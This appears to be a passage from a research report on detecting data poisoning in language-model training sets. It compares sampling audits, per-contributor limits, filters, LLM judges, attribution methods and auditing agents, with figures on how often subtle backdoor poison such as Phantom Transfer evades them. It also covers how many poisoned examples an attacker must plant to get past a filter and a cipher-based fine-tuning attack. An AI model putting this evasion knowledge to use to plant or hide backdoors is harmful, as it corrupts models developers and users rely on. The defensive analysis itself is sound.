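The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025, specifies random checks of AI training data. For each type of data, such as text or images, its reference method has assessors inspect at least 4,000 random items by hand, and at least 96% of them must be free of illegal or unhealthy content. Assessors also check at least 10% of the data with keywords or classifiers, and at least 98% of the data checked this way must pass.

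The manual check would rarely come across a small amount of poison in a large dataset. If 50 examples are poisoned, a reading of 4,000 examples has an 87% chance of including at least one of them in a dataset of 100,000, an 18% chance in a dataset of a million, and a 2% chance in one the size of Rufus-Air's. The automatic check covers a fixed percentage of the dataset, so its chance of including at least one is 99.5% at every size.

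Neither check would reject the dataset, however, because the pass marks are percentages. Even if all 50 poisoned examples landed in the manual sample and the assessors recognised every one, 98.75% of the sample would still be acceptable. To detect the attack, the assessors would have to treat the poisoned examples as signs of one rather than as tolerable errors.

This is a limitation of using the method against poisoning, which isn't its main purpose. Elsewhere, the standard addresses poisoning by requiring regular checks of the model for backdoors. Its rules for annotated data are also much stricter. Reviewers check a sample from each batch of ordinary annotations by hand and must discard the batch if they find any illegal or unhealthy content. For annotations meant to make the model safer, at least one reviewer must approve each item, so a poisoned example can get through only if reviewers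 fail to recognize it.

### Sampling by contributor

Poisoned examples come from particular people, so they aren't spread independently across a dataset. An auditor who knows who wrote each example might try to save effort by choosing people to check instead of examples. Whether this works depends on what the auditor knows about those people.

Suppose 1,000 contributors each wrote 1,000 examples, and one of them wrote all 50 poisoned ones. The developer can afford 58,000 readings and has three ways to use them:

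- Reading 58,000 examples at random from the whole set finds the poison with 95% probability.
- Reading 58 random examples by each contributor also gives 95%, because it covers the same share of the attacker's work.
- Reading everything by 58 randomly chosen contributors gives 5.8%, because the audit succeeds only if the attacker is one of the 58.

The last method does so badly because the first few dozen examples an auditor reads from each person are the most informative. After reading 58 of the attacker's examples, the auditor already has a 95% chance of having found poison, and reading the other 942 can add only five percentage points. When all contributors are equally suspect, no method beats reading the same share of everyone's work.

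The calculation changes if some contributors are more suspect than others. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 are new, and the developer has good reason to think that any attacker is 90% likely to be among them. With only 5,800 readings, a random sample of the whole set finds the poison 25% of the time. Using all the readings on the new contributors raises this to about 85%. But if the suspicion is unfounded and the attacker is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, checking only the new contributors lowers the chance to less than 10%.

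Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) collected training conversations from more than 13,500 volunteers for *OpenAssistant Conversations*. They ranked contributors on a "Trollboard" by the reports, negative labels and down-votes their messages had received, so that moderators could start with the worst. This is an efficient way to find people who write bad messages, but it would help against poisoning only if other volunteers tended to dislike the poisoned examples.

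An auditor can also use the number of examples each person has written. An attacker working alone who needs 50 poisoned examples must contribute at least 50. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) analysed WildChat-4.8M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, in *Bowling with ChatGPT*. Nearly 95% of its 2.6 million users had a single conversation, and about 99% had fewer than ten. An auditor looking for one person with 50 poisoned conversations could skip that 99%, who account for more than half of the data. This doesn't work if the attacker can appear as many different users.

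### How much the busiest contributors write

The number of people who wrote each dataset varies widely. The table draws on Zhang, Milli and colleagues' comparison of three preference datasets, including their own Community Alignment, and on the WildChat and OpenAssistant papers. HH is the larger Anthropic collection that includes harmless-base. The last column shows how many people, each contributing the average number of examples, it would take to supply 50.

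| Dataset | Size | Contributors | Average per contributor | Average contributors needed for 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 comparisons | 115 | 1,473 | 1 |
| PRISM | 27,172 comparisons | 1,500 | 18 | 3 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 | 65 | 1 |
| OpenAssistant | 152,867 human-written messages | over 13,500 | about 11 | 5 |
| WildChat-4.8M | 4,743,336 conversations | 2,641,054 | 1.8 | 28 |

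Some crowdworkers contribute far more than the average. In Anthropic's project, roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data when the company chose whom to keep working with. If that held for the whole of HH, those 20 made an average of about 6,800 comparisons each. One of them could have reversed 638, enough for the DPO attack, by mislabelling less than a tenth of their work. Anthropic reviewed these workers closely, but mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues, and it did not filter them by label quality.

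In paid annotation, a small share of the workers commonly does most of the work. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that the most active fifth of crowdworkers did 89% to 92% of the work in each of three image annotation datasets. Among volunteers, Kilcher and colleagues report that a small number wrote a significant part of OpenAssistant.

Conversations in WildChat are spread very unevenly across users. Karnam and colleagues give a standard deviation of 248 conversations per user around the mean of 1.8, which is possible only if at least one user had more than 34,000 conversations. But a WildChat user has less control over the data than a paid annotator, because the user writes the prompts and a chatbot writes the answers.

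Community Alignment's comparisons are spread much more evenly across annotators. The median annotator made 67, about the same as the average, so a few people can't have dominated the dataset. Fifty poisoned comparisons would be most of a typical annotator's work, and 638 would be all the work of about ten annotators.

### Limits on each contributor

A developer can keep contributions more even by accepting at most m examples from each person. An attacker who needs k poisoned examples must then control at least k/m contributors. With a limit of ten, the attacker needs 5 contributors to submit 50 poisoned examples, 25 to submit 250 and 64 to submit 638. Unlike a sample audit, the limit works even if reviewers can't recognise the poisoned examples.

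A larger dataset gives no extra protection if the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned examples. If each contributor supplies ten examples, a dataset of 100,000 needs 10,000 contributors and a dataset of one million needs 100,000, but an attacker who needs 50 poisoned examples needs only five corrupt contributors in either case. If the attacker instead needed to poison 0.1% of the data, the number of corrupt contributors required would rise from 10 to 100.

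A limit on examples per contributor also has no effect unless it is lower than the poison budget, and a limit that low can remove most of the data. HH had only 115 contributors, so a limit of 49 comparisons each would have left at most 5,635, about 3% of the total. A limit of 25 would have kept at most 39% of Community Alignment, and an attacker would have had to control two annotators to supply 50 comparisons, or 26 to supply 638. A limit of nine conversations per user would keep at least about 60% of WildChat, and an attacker would need six users.

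These numbers offer more protection when it is hard for an attacker to add contributors. Community Alignment's annotators came through a data-labelling company, completed training and took attention tests, so an attacker would have to recruit or impersonate 26 people to control 26 of them. On an open website, one person may be able to register 26 times, so the strength of a per-person limit depends on how well the site checks that each contributor is a different person.

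Per-contributor limits can also make it harder to remove the remaining poisoned examples after a reviewer finds one. If one contributor wrote all 50, the reviewer can remove the other 49 by deleting everything that person wrote, as OpenAssistant's moderators were able to do. If five contributors wrote ten each, deleting one person's work leaves 40. That might still defeat an attack like the German-answer one, which needed at least 50, but it would be safer to audit the other contributors more closely as well.

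Many recent datasets have few human contributors whose submissions could be limited. Every example in Rufus-Air's SFT data came from one of 17 public datasets, and other language models wrote many of the answers. These sources supplied about 530,000 examples each on average, so anyone who controlled one could include 50 poisoned examples and leave it almost entirely clean. Limiting each source to 49 examples to prevent this would have left only 833 in total. Several sources also contain answers from the same models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. If one of those models had a backdoor, poisoned answers could enter through several datasets at once, and the number of publishers would overstate how many parties an attacker had to compromise.

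## Whether reviewers and filters recognise a poisoned example

An audit can only find poison that reviewers recognise. Measured recognition rates range from 100% for harmful answers that follow an odd word to about 1% for poison with no visible trait. A recognition rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of clean examples that a reviewer or filter flags. A filter that flags 5% of the poisoned examples and 5% of the clean ones does no better than random selection.

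### Wrong labels and odd words

The clearest measurements of human reviewers come from images. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) had professional labellers at three companies inspect poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. At least three people inspected each version, and nobody inspected more than one. They caught most of the images with false labels, but in the worst settings they missed at least 85% of the poison. A false label contradicts its picture, so a careful person can see the error without knowing about the attack. The same should hold for a hostile review marked positive, although the study covered only one image dataset.

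Draganov and colleagues report the best range of results for text. They tried their filters on known attacks before trying them on their own. One filter compares how often each word occurs in the suspect data and in a reference dataset. The other is a language-model judge, GPT-5.1-mini, which reads 1,000 examples to pick out suspicious themes and then flags every example that matches one. Both filters flagged every poisoned example of the odd-word backdoor from *BackdoorLLM*, which makes a model comply with harmful requests. The word filter flagged no clean examples. The judge flagged 6% of them, but these were misaligned answers that lacked the odd word, so a developer would probably want to know about them anyway.

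The word filter was less reliable on poison that contained no odd word. Draganov and colleagues took two datasets from earlier work, one of facts that lead a model to adopt Hitler's persona and one about Israeli dishes, and set up the filters using inside knowledge of each attack. The judge flagged all the poison in both datasets, with a false-alarm rate of at most 0.07%. The word filter caught all the poison in the Hitler dataset but none in the one about dishes. In another test, a GPT-5 judge given the attacker's codebook separated 1,035 multiple-choice answers that carried a hidden code from 1,035 ordinary ones without error. Developers rarely have the codebook, and Draganov and colleagues give no rates for a judge without it.

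### Fluent poison

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* tested filters on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean ones. The attack was meant to make the model leak its training data, and the poisoned examples looked like ordinary mathematics exercises. A language-model judge, asked about safety and privacy among other things, flagged 4.1% of the poisoned examples, and only 1.7% of its flags were correct. This means it flagged about 4 poisoned examples and 230 clean ones. Since poisoned examples made up 1.9% of the data, flagging examples at random would have done slightly better.

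The researchers also ran three statistical anomaly detectors on the questions, the answers and the two together. Most combinations of detector and text caught no poison. The best result came from applying CVDD to the answers, which caught 38.8% of the poison, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Another detector caught 40% of the poison using the questions alone, but this seems to be about two questions out of five, because the researchers had already removed duplicates. The researchers also helped the detectors by setting them to flag 2% of the data, which was roughly the true share of poison.

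Many filters flag text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability, but they can miss fluent poison entirely. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* used the small model GPT-2 to score each input, and the poisoned inputs had lower perplexity than the clean ones. With false alarms held to 5%, the filter caught 2.8% of the poison in a general-knowledge task and none of the poison triggered by meaning.

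A filter based on training loss, which measures how badly a partly trained model predicts each answer, did even worse. In random pairs of one poisoned and one clean example, the filter rated the poisoned one as more suspicious 2.9% of the time for one task and never for two others. Guessing would give 50%. A developer who flagged the lowest scores instead of the highest would therefore have caught nearly all the poisoned examples in this test, but they would have to know in advance that poisoned examples would score low.

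### Poison with no visible trait

In Draganov and colleagues' own attack, Phantom Transfer, the poisoned answers never mention what the model is being taught to prefer. The table compares its results with those for more visible poison. The false-alarm rates for *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* are calculated from its published figures.

| Poison | Filter | Poisoned examples flagged | Clean examples flagged |
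|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance after an odd word | Word counts | 100% | 0% |
| Same | Judge | 100% | 6.0% |
| Facts suggesting Hitler's persona | Judge told about the attack | 100% | 0.07% |
| Leaking of training data | Anomaly detector (CVDD) on answers | 38.8% | about 1.3% |
| Same | Judge | 4.1% | about 4.6% |
| Benchmark-style examples | High perplexity | 0–2.8% | up to 5% |
| Phantom Transfer | Word counts | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% |
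| Same | Judge | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |
| Same | Judge told about the attack | 1.4–5.8% | not given |

The word filter flagged Phantom Transfer's poison about as often as clean data, mostly because of irrelevant features such as code formatting. The uninformed judge flagged the poison less often than clean data of the same kind, though the exact gap may not mean much because the judge chose new themes for each dataset. Even the judge that knew the target and the method flagged at most 5.8% of the poison. This figure somewhat understates the judge's ability, because the test data had already passed a screening by the same model.

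Human reviewers might do better, but nobody has checked. Draganov and colleagues say that the examples look harmless to them and that they did not formally test reviewers.

Unless the researchers state otherwise, every example in their datasets is poisoned, which an outside contributor could hardly arrange. This limits what the test shows about removal more than what it shows about recognition. When they deleted the examples the informed judge had flagged and trained GPT-4.1 on the rest, it named Catholicism as its favourite 66% of the time, compared with 64% after they deleted a random tenth of the data. But deleting the flagged examples left at least 94% of an entirely poisoned dataset, so the attack's success is unsurprising. The experiment shows that the judge can't recognise this poison, but not what would happen if a small amount of it were hidden in a large clean dataset. The attack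 might not work there in the first place, since its strength depended on the poisoned share.

Rewriting the data helped more than filtering it. When another model paraphrased every answer, the attack success rate, averaged over four targets and two OpenAI models, fell from 58% to 36%. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which seems to understate them, although the rate rose for one of the eight combinations of target and model.

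### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

A judge assesses the content of an example, while training-data attribution estimates how much the example contributed to the trained model's behaviour. Attribution can therefore, in principle, find poisoned examples that look innocent. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda compared the two approaches on Phantom Transfer data in *GhostBusters* (November 2026). They write that judges can work well when the behaviour is obvious from the documents, but that detection is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread over the dataset.

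The figures here come second-hand from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a summary written by an AI system. According to the summary, the data consisted of 4,000 poisoned answers, each with a clean counterpart, and the researchers replaced 40 of the poisoned answers (1%) with their counterparts. Before the replacement, the model mentioned the target 63% of the time.

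| How the 40 answers were chosen | Mention rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| At random | 61% |
| Language-model judge | 54% |
| MAGIC, an attribution method | 37% |
| SwapMagic, the researchers' own version | 31% |

If these numbers are right, attribution is much better than a judge at finding the examples that matter most. The judge's choices still had some value, so a judge that flags almost nothing when asked for a verdict on each example may nonetheless produce a useful ranking.

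These results don't measure how often the methods recognise a poisoned answer, because all 4,000 answers were poisoned and any choice of 40 would have been correct. The test also needed a clean counterpart for every answer and a known behaviour to trace. Another method, GradDiff, did not need the target's name. It produced themes such as devotional language for Catholicism and Soviet history for Stalin, which could at least help an auditor decide where to look. Barlark reports that the methods were slow and expensive, and that preliminary results in more realistic settings were negative. The researchers consider the task unrealistically favourable.

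### Detecting an attack and removing it

Suppose an attacker plants 250 poisoned examples in a dataset of a million. A developer deciding whether to reject the whole dataset needs to recognise only one of them. If a filter scans every example and has a 1.2% chance of recognising each poisoned one, independently of the others, it has a 95% chance of flagging at least one.

Removing the attack is much harder. To leave fewer than 50 poisoned examples, the filter has to catch at least 201 of the 250, or just over 80%. The number it catches varies by chance, so it needs about an 84% chance of recognising each one to have a 95% chance of success.

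If a filter that recognises 80% of the poison also wrongly flags 1% of clean examples, it flags about 200 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones, so only about 2% of its flags are correct. That may be acceptable for removal, because the developer can delete everything flagged without finding out which examples were poisoned, and lose 1% of the clean data. The loss does more harm if it falls on one kind of data, as it would with the word filter that reacted to code.

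A reviewer can detect poisoning by reading only a sample of the examples a filter flags. Even if 98% of the flagged examples are clean, a random 150 of them have a 95% chance of including a poisoned one. Without the filter, the reviewer would have to read about 12,000 random examples for the same chance, or 80 times as many.

An attacker who expects a filter can plant more poisoned examples. For 50 to get through, they would need to plant 250 against a filter that catches 80%, 1,000 against one that catches 95%, and 5,000 against one that catches 99%. But if 5,000 examples in a million are poisoned, a reviewer who recognises them needs to read only about 600 at random to have a good chance of finding one. A good filter therefore makes random sampling more useful, because the attacker has to plant more examples to get past it.

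Measured detection rates are seldom near the 80% threshold. Most are either 100% or below 6%, presumably because an attacker's examples resemble each other. CVDD is the exception. It caught 38 of 98 distinct poisoned answers, which is easily enough to reveal an attack, but removing them would still leave about 60. In the same study, 50 poisoned examples were enough to make one model reproduce training examples at 3.7 times the usual rate.

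Recognising one poisoned example can also help a developer find the others. If it contains an odd phrase, a text search will find every other example with the same phrase, and the developer can remove them with little extra work. The poisoned examples in Phantom Transfer contain no such phrase.

Deleting the right examples doesn't always remove the behaviour, at least when many other examples hint at it. Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* studied unwanted traits that nobody had planted but that one model had picked up from another's answers. One trait was doubting that the year was 2026. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts and identified the 734 whose answers mentioned a date. Replacing those answers with another model's removed the trait, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. Barlark likewise reports that replacing generally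 worked better than dropping for Phantom Transfer.

This is less of a worry for an ordinary backdoor, which should become unreliable once fewer poisoned examples remain than it needs. For diffuse traits, having a trusted model rewrite the suspicious answers would be safer.

### Scanning everything or reading a sample

An automated judge can scan a whole dataset cheaply. Rufus-Air's nine million SFT examples total about 44 billion tokens, so reading them all would cost about $44,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens.

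Whether the scan is worth even $44,000 depends on the ratio of the recognition rate to the false-alarm rate. When poison is rare, reading one flagged example is worth reading that many random ones:

value of one flagged example ≈ recognition rate / false-alarm rate

For the filter with rates of 80% and 1%, the ratio is 80. On Rufus-Air, reviewers using it would read about 6,500 flagged examples instead of 524,000 random ones, and the cost of review would fall from $3.7–11.8 million to $46,000–148,000. CVDD's ratio was about 30. The judge that looked for leaking of training data had a ratio of 0.9, so reviewers would have done better to read at random. The word filter on Phantom Transfer had a ratio between 1.1 and 1.4.

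The formula assumes that a reviewer can confirm that a flagged example is poisoned. If reviewers can't, a better filter doesn't help detect the poison, though it can still help remove it. A scan also can't find more poison than its recognition rate allows, even if people read more flags.

A developer can't calculate the ratio for an attack nobody has seen yet. They can plant harmless test examples of several kinds and measure how many the filter flags, but the test only covers the kinds of poison they thought of.

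One reason to keep reading random samples is that people may come across a new kind of problem, whereas a filter can only look for known kinds. In *Donkii* (2023), a study of ordinary errors in instruction-tuning data, three experts labelled each sampled example separately, then discussed it, and worked out the categories of error from what they read. The study left out toxicity and safety, which its researchers thought needed specialised work, so it does not show how often experts would notice poison.

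Sampling also measures general quality well. If 5% of a sample of 3,000 examples are bad, the developer can be 95% confident that the true share is between about 4% and 6%, whether the dataset holds 100,000 examples or ten million. Sampling deters carelessness too, because a reviewer who reads 30 examples from a contributor who gets one in ten wrong has a 96% chance of finding a mistake. It also catches attackers who poison many examples or make them obvious. If 1% of a dataset consists of harmful answers after an odd phrase, a reviewer who reads 300 random examples has a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

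The sensible approach that takes the least effort is therefore to scan every example with the filter, and have people read some of the flagged examples and a random sample of the rest. Only the random sample can show what the filter is missing.

### Testing the trained model

Reading the data can't always show whether an example is poisoned, because some effects appear only after training. The German answers that came from Clarke and colleagues' number lists are one example. Testing the trained model is also the only way to find out whether removing suspicious examples has worked.

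Direct questions helped detect models poisoned by Phantom Transfer. Draganov and colleagues asked the poisoned models questions such as "What's your favourite thing?", and a GPT-5 judge flagged a problem in 100% of the evaluations, compared with 30% for an unpoisoned model. Petri, an automated tool that uses one model to question another, hardly distinguished poisoned from unpoisoned models. Direct questions worked much less well when the planted preference appeared only after a trigger, because the auditors didn't know which trigger to mention.

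The training data can supply that missing clue. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had an AI agent decide whether a fine-tuned model was malicious. For each set of tools, they ran 20 audits on each of eight known attacks and five harmless fine-tuning jobs. The attacker in this setting supplies the whole dataset, so the detection rates are for whole jobs, not single examples.

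| What the agent could use | Attacks detected at 1% false alarms | At 0% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models only | 1.4% | 0% |
| Training data only | 23.1% | 18.1% |
| Data, questions and a test of harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 45.3% |
| All of these, with summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 6.2% |

Asking the models questions was nearly useless on its own, because many of them misbehaved only when a request came in a particular form. In one audit, the agent read three training examples, worked out the cipher they were written in, and used it to ask both the original and the fine-tuned model for bomb-making instructions. The original gave a confused reply and the fine-tuned model complied, which exposed the attack more clearly than the data or the model would have alone.

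The 56.2% detection rate depends on allowing one false alarm. There were only 100 audits of harmless jobs for each set of tools, so one false alarm is a rate of 1%, and allowing none cuts detection to 6.2%. The smaller set of tools in the third row looks like the better choice because its detection rate barely changes. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, and much stronger models now exist, so current detection rates may well be higher.

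Tests that don't use the training data have the same trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a method that examines a fine-tuned model and identifies the task an attacker has poisoned. At its most permissive setting, the method identified the right task for 72 poisoned models. When the researchers made it strict enough to flag none of 30 clean models, it identified the right task for only 27 poisoned models, and it still flagged one model in a set of 48 clean ones.
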